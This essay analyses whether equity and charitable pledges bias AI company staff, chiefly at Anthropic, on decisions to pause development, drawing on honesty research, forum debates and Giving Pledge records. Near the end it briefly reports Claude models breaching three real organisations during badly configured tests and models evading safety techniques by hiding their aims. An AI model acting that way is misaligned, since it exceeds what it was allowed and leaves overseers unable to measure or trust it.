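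The people who might suffer from a wrong decision are also hard to picture. *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) found that people cheated a group more readily than an individual when they learned only the total harm, but not when they saw what each member would lose. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, a pair of meta-analyses, found that pushing people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the victims were abstract (73 studies with 12,711 participants), but had no significant effect when the victims were concrete. A small increase in the risk of human extinction has 8 billion victims, almost all of them abstract to the person deciding, so a rushed decision about a release might be worse than a slow one.

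### Whether a pledge excuses later lapses

A pledge might also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the pledged money. Psychologists use "moral licensing" for the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. A founder who has promised 80% of his wealth to charity might feel that nobody could accuse him of greed, and so worry less about whether his remaining shares influence him.

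In a 2009 experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked students to write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then to say how much they would give to charity. Students who had used flattering words offered about $1, compared with $2.70 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering ones. Blanken and colleagues later failed in three attempts to reproduce results from this research.

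Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the studies to correct for this bias. One correction method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to roughly zero.

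If licensing exists, it is therefore probably small. Most of the studies also measured behaviour within minutes of participants doing or recalling a good deed, while a pledge lasts for years. A long commitment could have the opposite effect, because someone who has publicly promised to put the world ahead of her own wealth would look foolish if she then put her wealth first. The experiments on ambiguous evidence better support the view that pledges corrupt AI company staff.

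### Telling people about the conflict

Anthropic's prospectus discloses its founders' shareholdings. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest and found that it could make matters worse, even though people who know about a conflict can discount the advice.

Participants estimated how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high.

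| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.50 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

(Figures are rounded.)

The people making the estimates trusted the advice less after disclosure, but the advisers had exaggerated more, and the estimates ended up higher than with no disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the greater exaggeration. Advisers may be making up for the discount they expect, and they may also feel that clients who have been warned have only themselves to blame.

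Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. An Anthropic employee could reduce her own conflict by selling shares once the lock-up ends. Disclosure might therefore lead her to sell, even if it does little to correct any bias in what she says.

A donor who announces a pledge is making an unusual disclosure, because she is telling people that her conflict of interest is smaller than they thought. They may stop discounting her advice altogether, although she still has a charitable stake and often a large personal one. That would be reasonable only if the charitable stake didn't bias her.

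Colleagues might also be more forgiving of a bias that serves a good cause. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, found that people rated those who lied to help others as more moral than those who told the truth. But those judgements depended on what happened to the person deceived, and hardly at all on what the liar gained or lost. Colleagues who thought a biased safety assessment had endangered them would presumably not excuse it just because the money went to charity.

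### From a few dollars to millions

Wiltermuth's participants could gain at most $12 by lying about the third puzzle. The employee with a $40 million giving budget has more than three million times as much at stake. Wiltermuth notes that repeating the experiment with $5,000 would be interesting, but extremely expensive in a laboratory.

Larger sums don't always make people less honest. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. Staff were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet held money. In three countries, some wallets held about $94, and staff contacted the owner for 72% of those, compared with 46% of wallets with no money. Keeping a wallet with $94 apparently feels more like theft than keeping one with no money.

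A large stake may similarly deter an employee from knowingly falsifying a test result. It is less likely to stop her from interpreting the result in a biased way, because she never feels she is being dishonest. The stake also lasts for years. An employee who convinces herself that a pause is unnecessary may never learn whether it was needed, whereas a student who fools himself about a lawsuit finds out what the judge awarded.

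None of these experiments involved a choice that participants believed could affect human survival. That belief should make an honest person far more careful, not least because she would be among the victims. But it also gives her a better excuse for bending her judgement than helping a stranger in a laboratory would. If she plans to fund AI safety research with her shares, she can see a high share price as a way to reduce the danger, and a pause that lowers the price as a threat to safety. This argument might be right, which would make it very hard for her to tell whether she believes it because of the evidence or because of her shares.

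## What staff and their critics say about the conflict of interest

Anthropic staff and outside critics have argued openly about whether equity biases people who work on safety. Their fullest exchange followed Joe Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that he would soon help write the document that sets out Claude's character and values.

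Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and says a time may come when Anthropic, his new employer, should drop out of the race unilaterally. One of his worries about the job was that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

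### Whether people who judge safety should hold shares

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* prompted its main argument over equity on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. A commenter whom Carlsmith calls Adam, almost certainly Adam Scholl, asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking any equity. Adam thought anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally, he thought, they would also sell their shares in other AI companies, though he accepted that this is difficult when AI makes up so much of the stock market. Shares in their own employer worried him more because staff have far more influence over their value.

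Someone else objected that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity is probably wrong for the job anyway. The reply was that such a person may never face an obvious choice between money and human survival, since people can barely measure the risk from AI, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear. The experiments on ambiguous evidence support this reply and suggest that hiring honest people is not enough.

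Carlsmith accepted most of Scholl's objection. He agreed that staff with equity could lose a lot of money by deciding in favour of safety, especially the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He distinguished the risk that a shareholder misreads the evidence from the risk that they read it correctly but still put shareholders' interests above the world's. He wrote that refusing equity would greatly reduce both risks, though an employee might still keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

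He decided to take the equity anyway, at least for now, partly because of how much he could give away. He guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, had accepted theirs, depending on how much they end up donating and to what. He also wanted financial security, freedom in choosing later jobs, money for his own projects and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. His account is more believable because it includes these personal reasons, when he could easily have mentioned only the charities.

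Carlsmith said he might give up the equity later if his role or the situation changed. Doing so gets more expensive as the share price rises. Anthropic's shares went from $25.91 in the spring 2026 tender offer to $83 at the listing, so an employee who put off the decision in spring had to give up more than three times as much by November. The shares might also have affected Carlsmith's judgement by the time he decides.

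Carlsmith was unsure what AI companies should do in general. They could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable to everyone else's. If they did neither, they could pay safety staff less, or safety staff could come under pressure to turn down equity voluntarily. Carlsmith said lower pay would make safety work less attractive than work on more capable models, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money, as he thinks many strong researchers do.

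Paying the same amount in cash seems the best of these options, though it would have looked like a poor choice in hindsight. An employee who took $1 million in cash in spring 2026 still had $1 million at the listing, while $1 million in shares at the tender price had become $3.2 million. The people most willing to take cash would be those least confident that Anthropic's value would rise sharply, which may be a good thing in a safety evaluator.

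If employees turned down their equity and gave the same amount in cash instead, charities would also lose Anthropic's match, which applies only to shares.

Some organisations rely on disclosure instead. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a policy for risk assessments that lists Anthropic equity as a conflict to disclose in any investigation of the company. In investigations of other companies, the shareholder does not have to disclose it if a colleague without a conflict takes responsibility for the work. The policy does not list former employees without equity as an example, and they fall under more general rules. Someone who had moved all their shares into a donor-advised fund would presumably fall under those rules too, even though the amount they could give would depend on Anthropic's value until the fund sold the shares.

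### The employee who pledged half

Drake Thomas, who was working on pretraining at Anthropic as of October 2024, also replied. He called his pledge of half his equity legally binding and expected to donate most of the rest once he could sell it, which would leave him with less than a quarter of his equity. If he still works on pretraining, a pause would also stop his own work, regardless of his pledge.

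Thomas called pledged money that depends on Anthropic's success "still a source of bias". But he thought his own shares added very little to that bias, because he wants to fund much the same things as colleagues who together hold vastly more equity. He said that even without any shares, he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially.

The earlier example of an employee with a $40 million giving budget offers a check on the 99% figure. Staff pledges and the match total about $76 billion, so her budget is about 0.05% of the pool. If she cares equally about every dollar in the pool, she would keep 99.95% of her charitable stake after losing all her own shares. The 99% figure is therefore too low for her, as it would be for anyone with less than $760 million to give.

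But her colleagues won't all fund what she would. Let c be the value she places on a charitable dollar that a colleague directs, relative to one she directs herself.

| Value of a colleague's charitable dollar (c) | What the pool is worth to her | Her own $40 million as a share of her charitable stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $76 billion | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | $7.6 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | $760 million | 5% |
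| 0.001 | $76 million | 34% |
| 0 | nothing | 100% |

Thomas's argument therefore holds even if she and her colleagues disagree considerably about where to give. If she thought their donations did only a hundredth as much good as hers, her own shares would still make up just 5% of her charitable stake.

The argument is weaker for a donor who cares mainly about her own gifts, because giving up her shares would remove nearly all of her charitable stake. Most people probably feel less concern for other donors' gifts than they would defend in an argument. When Anthropic's shares fall, they don't react as if they had personally lost several billion dollars.

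Thomas's argument also covers only the charitable stake. The employee in the example has another $10 million for her own use, and giving that up would remove her entire personal stake. Scholl was mainly asking about this kind of loss. Thomas answered that he didn't remember his personal wealth being much of a factor when he decided to pledge. That is plausible for someone who plans to keep less than a quarter of his shares, but it is weak evidence about a colleague who has pledged nothing.

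If Thomas is right, people who own no shares can have the same charitable stake. A safety evaluator paid entirely in cash would have no personal financial stake, but if she shared her colleagues' hopes for the donated money, she would have almost as much reason as they do to want a high share price. So would an outside auditor or a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust who shared those hopes.

A ban on owning shares can't remove this stake, but early sales by the donor-advised funds would shrink it for everyone who cares about the pool. (Someone impartial enough to care about the whole pool should also care about everyone a catastrophe would kill, so by the earlier estimate a small cut in extinction risk would outweigh the loss.)

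Holden Karnofsky has made a similar argument about a much larger stake. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven co-founders. On the forum page *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as converting equity into cash.

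Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity and that the decision was hers. He added that her shares carried important votes, and that selling them would hardly change his conflict of interest, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about the company while married to its president.

The point about votes has become weaker since then, because a founder's vote in Founder LLC doesn't depend on how many shares she owns. The marriage would create a bias anyway, but it is hard to believe that the family fortune adds nothing to it, since the fifth that each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion at the listing price.

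### Whether anyone would notice the bias

Thomas also said that when he argues inside Anthropic for something commercially costly, he doesn't notice the value of his equity influencing him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it at such a moment. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that outsiders had good reason to worry about this and said they were entitled not to believe him, but he remained confident that his equity made up a tiny part of his bias. His introspection is weak evidence, because the students who misjudged the lawsuit hadn't noticed their bias either.

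He next argued that if his shares steered him, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. Other people could at least observe that effort. But another commenter in the thread reported spending much of the year on tax and donation planning and helping colleagues with theirs. Careful tax planning can come from greed or from wanting to give more, and someone who does little of it may just dislike paperwork.

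Greg Colbourn made a harsher charge on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the post also appeared. He said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of using convoluted reasoning to justify a job he knew was wrong. Richard Chappell, who said he had no personal stake in the matter, thought Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about the strength of the objections and the answers to them. Colbourn then complained that the post left out the option of opposing Anthropic from outside, for example by working towards an international treaty.

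It is very hard to settle this from the post alone, because an honest person who weighed the arguments and someone who had talked himself into the job could both have written it. The same difficulty arises in a smaller exchange on LessWrong, where someone asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he had got stuck on the condition about public support and wanted to think it through, but might still sign. Philosophers do get stuck on such things, but the hesitation was also convenient for a new Anthropic employee.

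He published many of his views on AI risk before he had any Anthropic equity, so if he later becomes much less worried, outsiders can check his reasons against his earlier writing. A change of view might also mean that he has learned something, and he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his new colleagues.

A clear answer to Michael Dickens's question of when Anthropic ought to stop competing would make this check easier. Carlsmith could write one down before his shares vest, and others could hold him to it afterwards. Asked something similar in an interview, Karnofsky said he would stop if a dangerously capable AI showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or rivals to act, and he didn't think he could draw a line in advance. That may well be the right way to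 decide, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people with shares.

### Friends and colleagues

Thomas thinks his surroundings distort his views far more than his equity does. He mentioned his secure, high-status job, his fear of being wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being among those who know what is going on. He estimated that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how someone thinks about these questions easily ten times as much as equity does.

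He could be right about the size. A safety researcher who calls for a pause may be asking close friends to abandon years of work, and she will still have to work with them afterward. In another discussion, a commenter thought this awkwardness would be a bigger obstacle than money to shutting down a project, at least for top executives, who are already so rich that they wouldn't feel the loss.

But equity can still bias staff in harmful ways even if friends bias them more, and equity is much easier to give up than friends. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* concluded that staff should refuse equity and plan explicitly for the influence of the people around them. The commenter thought that pessimists about AI have the same problem, but that people building a product with double-digit odds of destroying the world should meet a higher standard.

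The two influences are hard to separate at Anthropic because the friends own shares too. An employee who has given away everything still has friends at work whose houses and retirement plans depend on the share price, and perhaps some who have told a charity to expect millions. If she argues for a pause, she is asking them to lose money, even though she no longer has a financial stake herself.

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

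One commenter cared more about whether Carlsmith took equity than whether Thomas did, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a position where outsiders needed to see that he had no conflict of interest. Thomas agreed. He had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably committing all of his own equity to charity, or not taking possession of it, so that there would be one employee whom nobody could accuse of being biased by equity if things "got crazy". He didn't think this would have improved his judgement much.

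Equity can also make a warning more credible, because listeners know that a shareholder who calls a model too dangerous to release stands to lose money by saying so. The commenter who made this argument thought it applied only inside the company, where a shareholder can tell her colleagues that a pause would hurt her shares as well as theirs. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is good for the company, and many believe that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are.

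An invented example shows how an evaluator with shares can give more credible warnings but miss more dangerous models. Suppose a fifth of new models are dangerous. An evaluator without shares flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Her colleague with shares is slower to warn, and he flags 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
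|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is dangerous after a warning | 67% | 88% |
| Chance the model is dangerous after an all-clear | 5% | 9% |
| Dangerous models missed | 20% | 40% |

Anthropic's managers should take a warning from the shareholder more seriously than one from the other evaluator, but he misses twice as many dangerous models, so his all-clear is less reliable. Most people would rather have the other evaluator. The shareholder's extra credibility helps only once an evaluator has decided to warn, and when Anthropic hires an evaluator or grants her shares, nobody knows whether she will.

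A pledge changes this a little. An employee who has promised everything to charity can't say a pause would make her poorer, though she can say it would cost her charities money. Colleagues who know how much she cares about those charities might find that just as persuasive, but the public probably wouldn't.

### Charities that expect the money

The shared-pool argument applies even more strongly to organisations that hope to receive some of the money. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant argued that the movement has a conflict of interest, since its members believe that allies hold vast wealth in Anthropic and hope those allies will spend it on the movement's goals. The movement might then be too lenient towards Anthropic, criticise OpenAI too harshly or favour policies that suit Anthropic. People might also avoid criticising the company for fear of offending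 donors who wouldn't have minded.

He added that outsiders would be right to discount what effective altruists say about AI policy until they showed that the money hadn't influenced them, and that rivals such as OpenAI would have every reason to bring it up. As a partial remedy, he suggested keeping donors with Anthropic ties apart from the people who choose the grants.

People who work at these charities have a partly personal stake. An AI safety group that expands because it expects gifts from Anthropic staff may have to lay people off if the share price collapses. A researcher there could own no shares and still lose her job in a pause. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, charities connected with effective altruism lost grants that its foundation had promised. Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic's money is safer in one respect, because nobody would claw back donations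 from legitimately earned equity if the AI industry later collapsed.

The conflict of interest is strongest for groups that might check Anthropic's work. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, recommends that independent bodies review AI developers' safety claims and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the drafting, has noted that Anthropic staff could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits most likely to do these reviews. A reviewer could then meet the requirement and still depend on Anthropic's share price for much of next year's budget.

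Nonprofits have dealt with this in different ways, according to Transformer. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from staff at these companies. Transformer's publisher refuses such gifts, but its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so Transformer has an interest in the question it is reporting on.

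METR's refusals are the best evidence that a charity can resist the money, because METR gave up funding by refusing. But they don't fully remove the conflict of interest. If METR's staff expect Anthropic donors to fund related work they care about, they still have a charitable stake, whether or not METR itself takes the donors' money. Other nonprofits would probably find METR's example hard to follow, since its prominence makes it easier for METR to replace a donor.

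### Groups that campaign for a pause

Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer calls it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable won't receive much of the money from Anthropic shares. It also quotes a forum commenter who predicted that donors from the AI industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests.

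Coefficient Giving has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic staff, because newly rich employees are obvious candidates to become donors. It openly seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year and says it has raised over $300 million from outside donors for global health and wellbeing. It therefore has an interest in the employees' wealth, even though its main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, have moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit.

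This doesn't prove Elmore's accusation. A grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic might also turn down PauseAI US because it thought protests were ineffective or preferred regulation to a halt. Coefficient Giving admits that it provides a concentrated share of the money for AI safety and has urged other funders to correct its blind spots. That is some evidence against the idea that it wants to deny money to groups it dislikes, but such statements are easy to make. Elmore also has an interest in the dispute, since she is asking for the money.

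By March 2026, Transformer could trace $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and $401,250 from Anthropic staff to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Staff do fund people who want to regulate their employer, but Anthropic supports this kind of regulation itself, so the staff gifts fit the commenter's prediction about as well as the opposite one. The gifts are also weak evidence because they amount to about 0.002% of what staff have pledged.

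Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and fierce critic of effective altruism, warns that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competition unless someone can hold the whole industry to account. Yet he expects Anthropic staff to mostly keep their promises, and would be very enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry, because it is what they know best. Donors who did so would fund the groups whose independence is most in question.

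Comparing grants could test Elmore's accusation better than people's accounts of their own motives. If funders who aren't hoping for Anthropic money also turned down groups that campaign for a pause, a disagreement about strategy would be the simpler explanation. If they funded those groups generously while funders with close Anthropic ties did not, her accusation would look much stronger, especially if the gap had widened as Anthropic's value rose.

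## What pledgers have done so far

Anthropic's founders put their 80% pledge in writing only in January 2026, and the lock-up has kept most staff from giving much since the listing. But the company gave about 28 million shares to match staff donations in August, so staff must have donated between 9 and 28 million of their own, depending on who had the 3:1 match. That is 4% to 12% of the roughly 242 million shares they have pledged. The Giving Pledge is the best longer record of whether rich people keep such promises.

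### Whether billionaires keep their pledges

In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) judged that eight of the 22 US signers who had died (36%) had given away at least the promised half of their wealth, either in life or by will. The study counted a couple as one signer. It was written for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. People discussing the Anthropic founders online often cite this discouraging figure, but they wrongly apply it to the pledge's "original" signers. Only 14 of the 22 signed in 2010, the pledge's first year.

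The Giving Pledge doesn't track what its signers give, so Collins and colleagues compiled the numbers from foundations' tax filings, press reports and published rankings of donors. Chuck Feeney, who co-founded Duty Free Shoppers, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune while he was alive. David Rockefeller had planned to leave most of his money to charity, but much of his $3.3 billion estate was in trusts for his children, and he gave about a third. The aviation businessman Albert Ueltschi signed the pledge a month before he died in 2012. By then he had moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs, and his will would have left charity nothing if the US had had no estate tax that year.

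The count of eight deceased signers who gave at least half is uncertain. Collins and colleagues say the other 13 gave less than half, but that accounts for only 21 of the 22. They also value the 22 at $43.4 billion when they died and the 14 of them who signed in 2010 at $59 billion, which can't both be right. Some estates are still unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion, and his sister may still give away enough of it to make him the ninth.

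Their formula also counts bequests twice in the denominator. It divides everything a signer gave, in life and by will, by the signer's wealth at death plus everything given, but wealth at death already includes money left in a will. Someone who gave nothing in life and left every dollar to charity would score only 50%. By this formula the hotel heir Barron Hilton would score 44% and fail, but Collins and colleagues give him 77% and count him among the eight. From their figures for his gifts and his estate, about 62% looks right. They evidently worked out his share in some other way, and it is unclear how they calculated the rest.

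The 36% figure also makes the record look worse than it was. Signers who died had given an average of 43%, compared with the promised minimum of 50%, although donors like Feeney pull that average up. Most of those who fell short did give something.

Signers who are still alive have given much less. Of those who signed in 2010, 32 are still billionaires, and they have given an average of 17.8%. Only Laura and John Arnold have passed half. Lutz (2025) reported these figures in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, under a headline saying that only nine of the 256 signers had followed through. The nine are the Arnolds and the eight who died. The headline is unfair to the other signers, since most of them are alive and the pledge lets them wait until they die.

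Many of them have fallen behind because their fortunes grew so fast. The 32 are together 283% richer than in 2010. Collins and colleagues call this almost 19% a year by dividing the total by 15, but the compound rate is about 9.4%. Even at that rate, a donor has to give away nearly a tenth of her wealth every year to stop getting richer. MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion and is still getting richer because of her Amazon shares, according to Fortune (2026). Chuck Collins himself said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) that this was "not the fault of the billionaires".

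Anthropic's founders have grown rich much faster than that. When they made their pledge public, Forbes estimated that each had about $3.7 billion (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). At the listing price, each had about $20 billion. A founder who gives away 80% of that will keep about $4 billion, which is more than Forbes estimated they had when they pledged. That should make the pledge easier to keep, although it also means giving away about $16 billion instead of $3 billion.

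The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the study relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The study does count gifts to foundations, and the Arnolds qualified mainly through gifts to their own. Its data are incomplete, though, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. Donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors, and some signers give through private companies that publish little. If the study missed gifts, signers have given more than it found. Anthropic's staff will probably give mostly through donor-advised funds, so outsiders will find their giving even harder to check.

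Dropping a pledge has also become more respectable. The investor Peter Thiel has been telling signers to leave the Giving Pledge (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that the pledge letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the campaign's website in 2024 without explanation. A year later, Larry Ellison of Oracle said he was "amending" his commitment. Amodei would find it harder to drop his pledge quietly, because in the essay announcing it he criticised rich people in technology for their cynicism about philanthropy.

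### How a broken pledge changes the stakes

Each founder can revoke his pledge and keep the shares, and he would then bear the loss himself if the price fell. If the share price halved from $83, Amodei's 245.3 million shares would lose $10.2 billion in value. The table shows how that loss would be split between him and charity if he kept his pledge, and if he kept it only as well as the Giving Pledge's signers have kept theirs.

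| Share of his holding that he eventually gives | His own loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as promised | $2.0 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 69%, if he falls short in the same proportion as the signers who died | $3.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 43%, the average for the signers who died | $5.8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 18%, the average for the living signers of 2010 | $8.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

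The second row seems the fairest guess from this record. The signers who died gave 43% after promising 50%, or 86% of what they had promised. If Amodei gives the same share of his promised 80%, he will give away 69% and keep 31%. His personal stake would then be more than 50% larger than his pledge implies, but still less than a third of what it would be without a pledge.

His judgement today about a pause depends on what he now expects to do with the shares, not on what he eventually does. If he sincerely plans to give away 80%, he will see most of any loss from a pause as his charities' loss, so the pledge already weakens his personal stake in scaling. If he privately doubts that he will go through with it, his stake is larger than he has told the public. Outsiders can't tell which is true unless he completes the gift.

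### What Anthropic did about pausing in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February drops this commitment. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

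Anthropic had a plausible financial motive for dropping its promise to stop work. It was in talks with investors at the time, and the promise would have worried them. Within months the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The founders had announced their 80% pledge only four weeks earlier, so the pledge evidently didn't stop them from dropping a costly commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, is married to one of the founders.

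But someone with no shares could have made the same change, because if Anthropic stops alone, a less careful developer may take the lead and the world may end up no safer. The exception for a large lead also fits both explanations, since a company far ahead of its rivals can pause without letting them overtake it and without losing many customers.

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June, and on 4 June it published an essay arguing that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, points out. The timing looks odd because companies preparing to list usually try not to alarm investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) adds that Anthropic's support depended on its global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement. Those conditions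 may never be met, so Anthropic gave up very little by supporting a slowdown on these terms. Bloomberg also notes that critics have long called the company's warnings "doom marketing".

In July, AI company staff signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for pacing the whole frontier. An employee with shares could sign without much fear for her money, because a short pause by every developer would probably do little harm to the share price. But she was supporting something that could one day oblige her own employer to stop. She also had nothing financial to gain by signing, so if greed were her main motive, she could simply have declined.

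Anthropic did stop some of its own work that summer. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It said it had also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models learn by trial and reward.

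Here Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals, which it supposedly won't do. The pause was small, though, since the company kept selling its existing models and apparently continued the rest of its training. It also had a commercial reason to pause, because another break-in just before the listing could have hurt the share price far more than a few weeks of lost training.

OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's staff have had much less opportunity to pledge shares than Anthropic's, so this doesn't support the idea that pledges make a company readier to pause. But OpenAI would have found it hard to justify doing less after its agents attacked another company.

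In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). That is the only one of the three proposals that doesn't slow anything down by itself, and so the one a shareholder would choose. In Amodei's defence, no company can coordinate an industry alone, and an evaluator with access to the training runs could find something that makes it very awkward to continue. He also made this argument six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus became public, when a more cautious chief executive would have kept quiet.

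The prospectus takes the same position. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let the evaluators in but treats any real slowdown as a matter for the whole industry. The prospectus's warnings make that position uncomfortable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that some people within Anthropic share the concern about existential risk. The models have also got better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anyone deciding on a pause would then have weaker evidence, and a shareholder could more easily interpret it in the way that suits them. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety could fall behind.

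The money that charities would lose is a weak defense of this position. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. By the earlier estimate, a pause that cut this risk by 0.62 percentage points would make up for losing the staff pledges, the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund. So if Amodei is impartial and rejects a pause by Anthropic alone, he must think it would barely improve safety or would make things worse. He may be right, but his $20 billion in shares also gives him a financial reason to believe this.

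A company's prospectus is probably a better guide to its plans than its chief executive's essays, because the company can be sued for misleading investors. But thezvi thinks Anthropic understates in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic would slow down more readily than it tells investors.

A month later, Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run. At the time, its founders still had nearly all their wealth in its shares and most staff couldn't sell theirs. This episode fits a financial motive least well, but the delay was short, and delaying pretraining affects the products on sale only months later.

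Anthropic has therefore slowed down alone when it had little to lose, and has asked other developers to join it when it had a lot to lose. A selfish shareholder would behave this way, but so would an honest person who thinks long solo pauses are useless. Nobody outside the company knows of a test result in 2026 that warranted a long pause by Anthropic alone, so outsiders can't yet tell from its behavior which explanation is right.

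### Why the record can't separate pledgers from other staff

All of this evidence is about the company, so it is little help in judging whether people who pledged behaved differently from people who didn't. No public data seem to match pledges to opinions on a pause. Anthropic knows who has pledged but doesn't publish the names. Even a record of how employees used their special votes wouldn't help much, because almost all of those votes go to people who have pledged.

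If Anthropic's staff signed letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* more often than OpenAI's, that would not by itself show that pledges were the reason. Anthropic matches its staff's gifts generously and OpenAI is not known to match them at all, but researchers who worry about AI may also prefer to work at Anthropic. Those researchers would be more likely to sign wherever they worked and whatever happened to their shares.

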